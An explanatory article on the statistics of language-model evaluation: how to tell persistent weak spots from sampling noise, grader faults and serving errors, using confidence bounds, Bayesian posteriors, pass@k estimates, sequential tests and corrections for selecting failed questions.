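# Telling a language model's persistent weaknesses from chance failures

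## What is a persistent weak spot, and what else can make a model fail?

A persistent weak spot is a question or class of questions on which a language model's chance of answering correctly stays low over time, across fresh attempts and across rewordings that keep the meaning. Many answers marked wrong have other causes. The model may have been likely to answer correctly but failed by chance, or the grader may have rejected a correct answer.

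The usual test of a model doesn't distinguish these cases. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with official answers, and a typical test run asks the model each question once and marks the reply right or wrong. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to sort about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and 35 datasets into 17 types. Faulty logic was the most common type, but others included broken formatting and unjustified refusals. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, examined 5,808 wrong answers by three Korean models in a similar way. On questions that required only recalling a fact or rule, they attributed about 9% of the wrong answers to invalid replies or defective questions, which don't show what the models knew or could do, and the rest to gaps in knowledge or mistakes in applying it.

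### How the same question can go right and then wrong

A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

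A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it converts scores into probabilities. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "7" with a score of 2 and "9" with a score of 1. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* uses 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4 as examples of low, medium and high temperature. At those temperatures, the model writes "7" with probability 99.3%, 81% and 67%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a procedure called greedy decoding.

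Small chances of error add up over many steps, so a model that is nearly always right at each step can still fail a question on one attempt and pass it on the next. This variation is called sampling noise. If a solution has 30 steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98 and can never repair a mistake, it reaches the right answer with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Real models do sometimes catch their own mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration.

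Testers sometimes try to remove sampling noise by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. According to Cohere's developer guide, *predictable outputs*, consecutive requests with the same seed give the same tokens, though updates to the model may invalidate the seed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes repeatability only as a "best effort" and provides a code that lets callers notice changes in the system running the model. A fixed seed repeats one random draw, so a model with an even chance of passing a question will pass it every time or fail it every time, still by luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the method "brittle" because it works only on the exact same model.

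Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned in its 2025 documentation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the order in which the hardware adds up numbers depends on the shape of that batch. A different order changes the last digits of the tokens' scores, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues repeated greedy runs of the same wording and compared them in pairs. One run was right and the other wrong in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

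### Success probability

An attempt is one independent run of a model on one question, marked right or wrong. The configuration is everything that stays fixed between attempts: the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the thinking budget (how much the model may write for itself before it answers), the tools and the marking rule. The success probability of question x is then

p(x) = the chance that one attempt at x comes out right under the given configuration.

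*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) calls this quantity the "expected success rate" and uses it to measure how hard a question is for a particular model.

Nobody can read p(x) off a single attempt. Take three invented questions:

| Success probability | One attempt fails | At least one of five attempts succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | over 99.99% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |
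| 0.02 | 98% | 10% | practically 0% |

One wrong answer could come from any row, though it is almost twenty times as likely when p(x) is 0.02 as when it is 0.95. A tester who asks a thousand easy questions, each with p(x) at 0.95, should still expect about fifty failures. Telling the rows apart takes repeated attempts and a confidence bound, which is a limit on p(x) calculated from the number of successes.

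A right answer can also mislead, because blind guessing among four options on a multiple-choice test succeeds a quarter of the time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and treats a majority of correct attempts as stronger evidence than a single correct one. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues write that success on a challenge proves competence, whereas failure can have many causes, but the claim about success is too strong for multiple-choice tests.

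### Six explanations for a wrong answer

Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to check. The tester repeats the question several times under the same configuration, and a mixture of right and wrong answers points to noise. There is no sharp line between noise and inability, though. A model that answers correctly half the time (p(x) = 0.5) has the ability but does not show it reliably.

Repeating a question does not reveal whether the question or its answer key is faulty. If the official answer is wrong, a model can give the same correct answer in twenty attempts and be marked wrong every time, so its measured success probability is zero. A person who solves the question independently can expose the fault by reaching the model's answer or by finding that the question has no single answer. If several unrelated models agree on one answer that contradicts the key, that is weaker evidence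 of a fault.

Misreading the model's output produces the same false zero. A program usually marks the replies by searching for an answer in an expected form, and it may miss a correct answer in another form. To catch this, the tester has to read the raw replies. OpenAI's interface also reports why the model stopped writing, so a tester can see whether a reply ended naturally or hit its length limit before reaching an answer.

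Some failures come from the wording or format of a question. In these cases, the model keeps failing the question as written but succeeds once someone rephrases it without changing its meaning. Faghih and colleagues compared pairs of answers by the small model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two answers to different but equivalent wordings.

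A fault in the serving system, meaning the machines and software that deliver the model's answers, can pass for stupidity. Empty replies and error codes point to it, as do failures that bunch together on one day or at one provider. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark derived from money-laundering data, contains a striking case. The model Qwen3.5-27B returned nothing at all in 38.7% of cases, because the interface rejected the requests over a mismatch in how much text they could hold. Its score of 16.0% put it sixth of seven models. Among the cases that it did answer, it was right about 26% of the time, which would have put it second. (The rejected cases may have been harder than average, so second place is not certain.)

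If the success probability stays low after all these checks, the remaining explanation is that the model lacks the skill. This conclusion is only as good as the checks, but it can also be supported by positive evidence. A model that lacks a skill should also fail on new questions that need the same skill, and on easier versions of the task that remove other obstacles. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test. They gave models the knowledge that a question required, and failures to apply it persisted. That is better evidence of a weakness in applying knowledge than any number of wrong answers to the original question.

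### A hard question and a hard region

A region is a class of questions defined by a rule or generator from which a tester can draw new members. For example, "What is 4,738 × 9,126?" is one question in the region "Multiply two four-digit numbers." A model may fail persistently on that question without being weak in the region, perhaps because of something peculiar to those digits. It may also be weak in the region and still get 2,000 × 3,000 right every time.

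Wang gives the distinction a mathematical form by splitting the variation in marks into two sources. Prediction noise comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from having drawn these questions rather than others. For answers marked 0 or 1,

total variance = Varₓ[p(x)] + Eₓ[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

where the first term is the variance of the success probability from question to question (data noise) and the second is the average variance within a question (prediction noise). Suppose that a region consists in equal parts of questions like the three in the table. The average success probability is 0.49 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.144 is data noise and 0.106 prediction noise. Further attempts at the same questions average away the prediction noise and leave the data noise untouched. To learn about the region, the tester needs more questions.

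The average alone also doesn't show whether the model is equally unreliable on every question in the region. If every question had a success probability of 0.49, the average would be the same and the data noise would be zero. The mixed region instead contains some questions that the model nearly always answers correctly and some that it almost never does, and anyone looking for persistent weak spots would want to find the second group.

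Sometimes people care about specific questions rather than the region, so prediction noise is the only noise that matters. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a famous open problem in mathematics.

### Hard for which model, and under which settings?

A model's probability of success depends on its configuration, so "hard" always means "hard for this model version under these settings". Difficulty for people is a poor substitute, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* distinguishes the two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions that are easy for people but that strong models still get wrong.

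Changing only the thinking budget can change which questions are hard for a model. When Faghih and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, average accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by only 3 points. But the models answered more of the equivalent wordings correctly for 25% of the questions, and fewer for 32%. A list of weak spots made with thinking off would therefore have been wrong about many questions with thinking on.

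Testers can also change settings by accident. In OpenAI's interface, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while earlier models default to medium effort, so a tester who changes only the model name also changes the reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists an option that passes a request to a substitute model when the requested one declines it on policy grounds. With that option on, the tester needs to check which model answered. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Greedy decoding is therefore unavailable for those models, and repeated attempts are the practical way to deal with sampling noise.

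### Why the distinction matters

To repair a model, developers need to know why it fails. Extra training in reasoning will not fix a faulty marking program. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot reliably guide improvement unless they separate the causes of failure.

A company that deploys a model often needs to know whether trying again will help. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the company can recognize a right answer, five attempts are enough 97% of the time. If the chance is 2%, five attempts are enough about 10% of the time, and the company would do better to send the task elsewhere.

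Noise can also look like a difference in ability between models. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significant under the simplest statistical test. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many attempts reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

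Testing each prompt only a few times causes the most trouble for safety claims. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent safety-related prompts to a model 100 times each at several temperatures and counted unsafe replies. The rate was 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater interprets the 5.5% as random failure, but it is an average over prompts, and a few prompts that fail every time would produce the same figure and need a different remedy. In either case, Broadwater is right that three or fewer samples per prompt can hide important differences between models. The same warning applies to claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts will fail a single test 98% of the time, but someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least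 one success.

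## How many attempts separate a hard question from bad luck?

The number of attempts depends on how low a success rate the tester wants to establish. Five failures in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a model gets a question right less than half the time. To conclude with the same confidence that the model gets it right less than 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 failures in a row.

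Both figures come from treating n attempts at a question as n flips of a biased coin that comes up "right" with an unknown probability p, short for p(x). This assumes that p stays the same across attempts and that no attempt affects another.

### When every attempt fails

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes. To find an upper limit, the tester looks for the value of p at which the run would have only a 5% chance:

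(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The tester rules out any higher p because it would make the run even less likely. When p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
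| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.0495 | 0.051 |
| 299 | 0.00997 | 0.0100 |

The shortcut always gives a slightly high estimate, so it is cautious. With only five attempts, it is too rough to be useful.

"95% confidence" describes the procedure. Whatever the true p is, a tester who follows the procedure on one question will set the limit below p at most 5% of the time. A tester who follows it on a thousand questions should expect some of the limits to be too low.

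### When some attempts succeed

The same reasoning works after s successes in n attempts. The tester looks for the p at which s or fewer successes would have a 5% chance:

Σₖ₌₀ˢ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The solution, called the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s, so there is no need to solve the equation by hand. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) gives the two-sided version of this formula. One success instead of none raises the limit from 0.26 to 0.39 for 10 attempts, and from 0.095 to 0.15 for 30.

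A tester who insists on 59 straight failures will usually miss a question with p = 0.02. The question is very hard for the model, but the model will fail it 59 times in a row only 30% of the time. Allowing a few successes over more attempts catches such questions more often. One success in 93 attempts, or four in 181, also puts the limit just under 0.05. The same question would have at most one success in 93 attempts about 44% of the time, and at most four in 181 about 70% of the time. The tester has to choose the standard before starting.

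A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit, and it usually splits the 5% error equally between the two limits. After zero successes in n attempts, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For ten attempts that is 0.31, compared with 0.26 for the one-sided limit. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues use a two-sided interval in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) to bound the chance that a given prompt draws a harmful reply. Published limits can therefore differ for the same data, so a report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

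Many evaluations use a different interval, which rests on the normal distribution. With p̂ = s/n, the observed success rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula is unreliable at low success rates, which are the ones that matter in a search for weak spots. If all ten attempts fail, p̂ and the interval's width are both 0, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. With one or two successes in ten, the lower limit falls below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

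The Wilson interval repairs the formula. The normal interval estimates the spread of results from the observed rate, which is why the spread vanishes at 0% and 100%. Wilson's method takes each candidate value of p in turn and works out the spread that this value would produce. It keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The result, with z = 1.96, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

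After zero successes, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested whether models correctly close code blocks in Markdown, a syntax for formatting text. Under some conditions, a model failed on all 180 prompts, giving a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100% for the failure rate. Each prompt was different and was tried once, so the interval describes a type of prompt. If a model failed all 180 attempts at one question, the same formula would give an upper limit of 2.1% for p.

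The following table compares two-sided 95% intervals for p after ten attempts. The last row uses a Bayesian method.

| Method | No successes | One success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −0.09 to 0.29 |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.31 | 0.003 to 0.45 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.002 to 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.41 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favors Wilson for right-or-wrong marks, based on a score that rewards both narrowness and accuracy. This is good advice for describing a model's performance.

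For a claim that a question is hard, the more serious mistake is setting the upper limit on the model's success rate too low, so the wider Clopper-Pearson interval is a better choice than Wilson's. If the true success rate were 0.278, just above Wilson's upper limit for ten failures in ten attempts, the model would still fail all ten about 4% of the time, more than the 2.5% that the interval is supposed to allow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate only 89% of the time in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 0.95. The coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals almost never fell below 95%.

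### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods answer a more direct question: given the results, how probable is each value of p? They need a prior, which is a distribution that describes what the tester believed about p before the first attempt. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

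With a uniform prior on the success rate, the posterior mean after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten failures in ten attempts give a Beta(1, 11) posterior, which has a mean of 0.083 and 95% of its probability below 0.24. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit is the same for eleven failures in eleven attempts, so the uniform prior affects this upper limit as one extra failure would.

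The tester can now say that p is below 0.24 with 95% probability, which the confidence limit did not justify. But this conclusion is only as reliable as the prior. Someone who knew that the model usually does well on such questions might start from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9, and would then estimate p at 0.45 after the same ten failures.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, used the uniform prior to rank models. They simulated eleven models as sets of 30 biased coins, one for each question, so that they knew the correct ranking. The Bayesian estimate approached that ranking in fewer attempts per question than pass@k, a common measure that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Models with similar success rates still took many attempts to rank correctly. For two simulated models with average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621, the method got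 the order right 83.7% of the time with 80 attempts per question. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 per model across the 30 questions.

They then ran real models 80 times on each question from four mathematics competitions. The Bayesian ranking of eleven models reached its final order after an average of 44 attempts per question on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On the 2025 AIME, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 attempts.

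The comparison on real models is somewhat biased toward the Bayesian method, because the "correct" order was the method's own ranking after 80 attempts. The advantage is also only over pass@k, since Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior the method ranks models exactly as the plain average does. It does add a measure of uncertainty, which shows when two models are too close to separate.

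### pass@k and pass^k

For a single question, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Putting s/n in place of p gives biased estimates whenever k is greater than 1, because the average of a power differs from the power of an average. The unbiased estimators are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

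pass^k: C(s, k)/C(n, k)

A tester can estimate pass@k and pass^k by considering every possible group of k attempts from the n on record. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and k is 2. Both attempts fail in 21 of the 45 possible pairs, so at least one succeeds in the other 24, and the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Both attempts succeed in 3 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages these estimates across questions.

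A low pass@k at large k is evidence of inability, since the model failed despite many attempts. A high pass@k with a low pass^k suggests unreliability, because the model can find the answer but does not find it every time. But luck can inflate pass@k. Ten blind guesses on a question with four options will include at least one right answer 94% of the time.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, provide a clear example of the difference. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and each model attempted each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average success rate:

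| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks failed in all 20 attempts | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Astra fails mostly on tasks it seems unable to do, while Kimi-K3 can do nearly everything some of the time. A search for persistent weaknesses would therefore find far more candidates in GPT-6 Astra. These are only candidates because a model that fails a task in all 20 attempts could still have a success rate of nearly 0.14, and because Li and colleagues count technical errors as failures.

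They also estimate pass^k as (s/n)ᵏ instead of using the unbiased estimator, which is zero whenever a model has fewer than k successes and so cannot distinguish between weak models. Their estimate is biased upward. It gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, although the model passed only 13.4% of the tasks in all 20 attempts.

An estimate of pass@k also needs a confidence limit. After n failures in a row, the estimate of pass@n is zero. But the 95% upper limit on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is the value at which n attempts would all fail with probability 0.05. The upper limit on pass@n is therefore 95%, however large n is. Ten failures in a row don't rule out, at 95% confidence, that another ten attempts would very probably include a success.

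### Stopping when the result looks convincing

The limits so far assume that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. Testers may be tempted instead to check the results after each attempt and stop only when they look convincing. This is called optional stopping, and it makes the stated confidence too high, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a convincing result.

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, and a tester recalculates the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit after every attempt, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.5. Within 30 attempts, the tester has about a 13% chance, rather than at most 5%, of wrongly concluding that the model fails more often than it succeeds. If the tester keeps going indefinitely, this error is certain to happen eventually.

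Some early stopping is harmless. A tester who plans 59 attempts can stop at the first success, because the only claim being tested, that p is below 0.05, requires all 59 to fail. This saves many attempts on easy questions. If p is 0.5, the test ends after two attempts on average.

More flexible plans need a sequential test, which is designed for checking results repeatedly as they come in. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. You can think of it as a series of bets. A gambler who thinks the question is hard starts with $1 and bets on failure at each attempt, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if the question were not hard. If the question is not hard, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting continues. So if the gambler reaches $20, the tester can reject, at 95% confidence, the idea that the question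 is not hard, regardless of how often anyone checked the results.

Wald's test requires the tester to decide what to test before sampling starts. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) deals with a case where this is impossible, because a program generates answers until one clearly has a majority, and the leading answer can change along the way. Wald's guarantee fails there, so the paper replaces his test with a separate bet on every answer that appears.

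A confidence sequence does the same job for intervals. It is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, so, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval remains valid wherever sampling stops. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper about testing explanations of how models work internally, gives a simple recipe. It splits the permitted error δ among all possible looks, with 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth, and sets the interval at

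p̂ ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

This recipe is easy to use but very loose when p is near zero. After 30 straight failures, its upper limit on p is 0.43, compared with 0.095 for a plan fixed in advance. Methods based on betting do much better here.

Bayesian posteriors don't depend on why the tester stopped. With a uniform prior, ten failures in ten attempts give Beta(1, 11) whether the tester planned ten attempts or lost patience. Using a posterior doesn't restore the 5% error rate for a particular question, though, and the result still depends on the prior.

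*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once the interval for a question or group of questions is narrow enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, it would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97% while changing the overall scores by an average of 0.006. Those scores are averages over many questions, so the result doesn't show that fewer attempts are enough to judge a single question.

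When estimated performance falls below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that sampling continues and a rare success has more chance to appear. The nine trials did not test this feature, because their lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

### A worked example

A tester calls a question hard if they are 95% confident that p, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is below 0.2. Fourteen attempts are enough if they all fail, because the upper bound on p is then 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 0.193. The tester runs 14 attempts, and the model succeeds once, on the ninth.

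The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for one success in 14 is 0.30, so the test has not shown that the question is hard. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 14), which gives an 83% probability that p is below 0.2. This suggests that the question is hard, but the probability is short of 95%.

The tester then runs eight more attempts, and all fail. One success in 22 gives a limit just under 0.2, but this doesn't justify declaring the question hard, because the tester added the eight attempts only because the first result was disappointing. If p is exactly 0.2, the chance of 14 straight failures is 4.4%, and the chance of one success in the first 14 attempts followed by eight failures is another 2.6%. The procedure therefore gives a false verdict 7% of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

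A sequential test would have allowed the extension. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.225 after each failure and by 0.1 after each success, and declares the question hard if the stake reaches 20. (The multipliers compare how well p = 0.02 and p = 0.2 predict each result: 0.98/0.8 for a failure and 0.02/0.2 for a success.) If p is 0.2, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.225 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1

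so the stake has no tendency to grow, and if p is higher it tends to shrink.

With no successes, the stake passes 20 after 15 failures, only one more than the fixed plan required. With one success, it passes 20 after 27 failures, or 28 attempts in all. After 22 attempts the stake is about 7, so the tester needs six more failures to reach a sound verdict. The simple confidence sequence from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* would have needed 183 straight failures to bring its limit below 0.2.

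### When attempts are not independent

Every formula here assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts that share something that affects the outcome provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, a model that sees its earlier answer in the same conversation may repeat a mistake in it. A program may also save a reply and return the same text each time, or send the same random seed with every request.

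When a model uses tools, one attempt can change the files or databases that the next relies on, so Li and colleagues restore each task to its starting state before every attempt. Broadwater checked that the records held 100 distinct samples for each prompt and temperature, which guards against counting one reply many times.

Even a weak link between attempts is expensive. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, n attempts carry roughly as much information as

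n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 30 attempts are worth about eight, and 30 straight failures put p below about 0.3 instead of 0.095.

At temperature 0, the extreme case, there is no random draw, so ten attempts produce the same text, apart from small variations between servers, and count as one observation. For example, a model might approach a question in one of two ways. At temperature 1, it chooses the first, which always leads to a wrong answer, with probability 0.55, and the second, which always leads to the right answer, with probability 0.45. At temperature 0, it always takes the first approach and fails. Ten failures would suggest that the probability of success, p, is below 0.26, but p is 0.45 at temperature 1 and 0.43 at temperature 0.7.

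The failures do show that the model gets the question wrong at temperature 0, which is useful to someone who will run it that way. They are weak evidence about p at other settings, because temperature is part of the configuration. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's replies to a single prompt at two ordinary settings and saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0. To estimate p at the settings people use, a tester has to sample at those settings, with a fresh conversation and a new random draw for each attempt.

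## Why do collected failures look worse than they are?

A list of questions that a model got wrong usually includes many that it normally gets right. The tester picked those questions because of one unlucky attempt, so if the tester runs the whole list again, the model does better even though it hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 1,000 questions once each. Its success probability p is 0.95 on 900 easy questions, 0.5 on 50 middling ones, and 0.02 on 50 hard ones. It will fail about 119 questions: 45 easy, 25 middling and 49 hard. The model rarely fails an easy question, but there are so many of them that they make up more than a third of the failures.

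| Failures in a row | Questions left | Truly hard | Chance that a new attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 5% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 119 | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 63 | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 47 | 96.7% | 3.6% |

The model scores zero on the 119 failures because the tester chose only items it got wrong. On a new attempt, the same model would get 47% of them right. A developer who adjusted the model between the two attempts could easily mistake this increase for an effect of the adjustment.

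Repeated testing shortens the list of failures with relatively few attempts, since only the questions the model is still failing need another try. Five rounds take about 1,280 attempts instead of 5,000. However, the model answers about five of the 50 hard questions correctly once by luck, and those drop off the list.

This first stage, screening, finds candidates. In the second stage, confirmation, the tester runs the selected questions again and counts only the new attempts. Without confirmation, the tester has 47 questions with a measured success rate of zero, which the selection rule would have produced whatever the true rates were.

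### Problems that failed 128 times

Even much stricter screening leaves some questions that the model can sometimes answer. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They then generated 1,280 new answers to each problem with the same model and settings. On average, a set of 128 new attempts per problem solved about 19.5% of the problems at least once.

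If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 128 screening attempts, and the problem will enter the collection, with probability (1 − p)¹²⁸. When p is 0.5%, that probability is 53%. The model then has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128 attempts.

The problems were still very hard for this model, which got only 0.23% of single attempts right. Some of those successes may be marking errors, because a language model compared each answer with the official one. Wrongly accepting one reply in about 430 would produce the whole 0.23%. The experiment therefore suggests that the model can solve these problems but almost never does.

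### How success probabilities spread across questions

To predict how many failed questions a model will answer correctly on a retry, a tester needs to know how p varies across questions. Testers often describe this variation with a beta distribution, the same family used earlier as the prior for a single question. Its parameters, a and b, give an average success probability of a/(a + b). A small a puts many questions close to p = 0, and a small b puts many close to p = 1.

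Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate a and b directly from the number of successes on each question. For given values of a and b, the probability of s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) · B(s + a, n − s + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. They multiply these probabilities across all questions and choose the a and b that make the product largest. The number of attempts can differ from question to question, so a tester can spend more of them on the questions that look hardest. Simulations by Kazdan and colleagues favored this strategy when a few very hard questions sat among many easy ones, although they could not isolate its benefit on real benchmarks.

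Once the tester has a and b, the best estimate for a question with s successes in n attempts is

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the question's own success rate, s/n, and the group's average. The question's own rate gets the weight n/(a + b + n), so it counts for more as the number of attempts grows. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results toward the group's average.

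In the invented example, a beta distribution with the same average and variance as the 1,000 questions has a = 1.02 and b = 0.14. After one failure, the question's own success rate of 0% gets a weight of 46%, and the group average of 88.1% gets the other 54%. The estimate is 47%, which matches the table.

After two failures, however, the same distribution gives 32% instead of the correct 15%, because the example has a cluster of hard questions near zero that a beta distribution with these parameters lacks. Shrinkage corrects for luck only as well as the assumed distribution fits the questions, so it can't replace new attempts.

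### Why some failures always recover

The beta distribution also explains why 128 failures weren't enough to remove every solvable problem. On a single question, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. The average over many questions falls much more slowly:

share of questions failing k times = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ constant × k⁻ᵃ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A quantity follows a power law if it changes in proportion to a fixed power of k. The easier questions leave the pool early, and the remaining ones have smaller and smaller success probabilities, so progress keeps slowing.

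In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in the Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems. The curve for each problem was exponential, but the curve for the average was a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of p also follows a power law near zero.

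Under a power law, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 2⁻ᵃ. So among questions that have failed k times, the next k attempts will solve a share of about

1 − 2⁻ᵃ

This share is the same whether k is 100 or 10,000. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted the beta distribution to older models' results on mathematics and coding tasks and typically found a value equivalent to a = 0.35. That would mean about 22% of the failures recover with each doubling of k.

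The 19.5% that Labiad and colleagues measured implies that *a* is close to 0.31. If that is right, the average success probability after 128 failures should be about 0.31/128, or 0.24%, and they measured 0.23%. If all 1,000 problems had shared a success probability of 0.23%, 128 new attempts at each would have solved 26% of them, more than the 19.5% measured.

In a separate experiment, they ran the same model on 178 problems from another dataset that it had failed 100 times. The power law predicts that 50 new attempts would solve about 12% of them, and the model solved 11.8%. The general pattern fits, though a match this close on 178 problems is partly luck, and two smaller models recovered more often, at 17% and 18%.

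No number of consecutive failures justifies writing "the model cannot do this". More failures lower the plausible values of p, the model's chance of success on each attempt, but if the power law holds, the model will still solve some of the remaining questions with more attempts. A tester can report an upper limit on p instead. For a question chosen in advance, 128 consecutive failures put that limit at 2.3% with 95% confidence.

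### Testing many questions at once

Confidence limits need a further adjustment when a tester applies them to a whole list of questions. Suppose the tester declares a question hard if the model fails it 59 times in a row, which puts p below 0.05 with 95% confidence. If 1,000 questions all had p exactly equal to 0.05, the model would fail nearly 50 of them 59 times in a row by chance, and every question on the tester's list would be wrongly declared hard.

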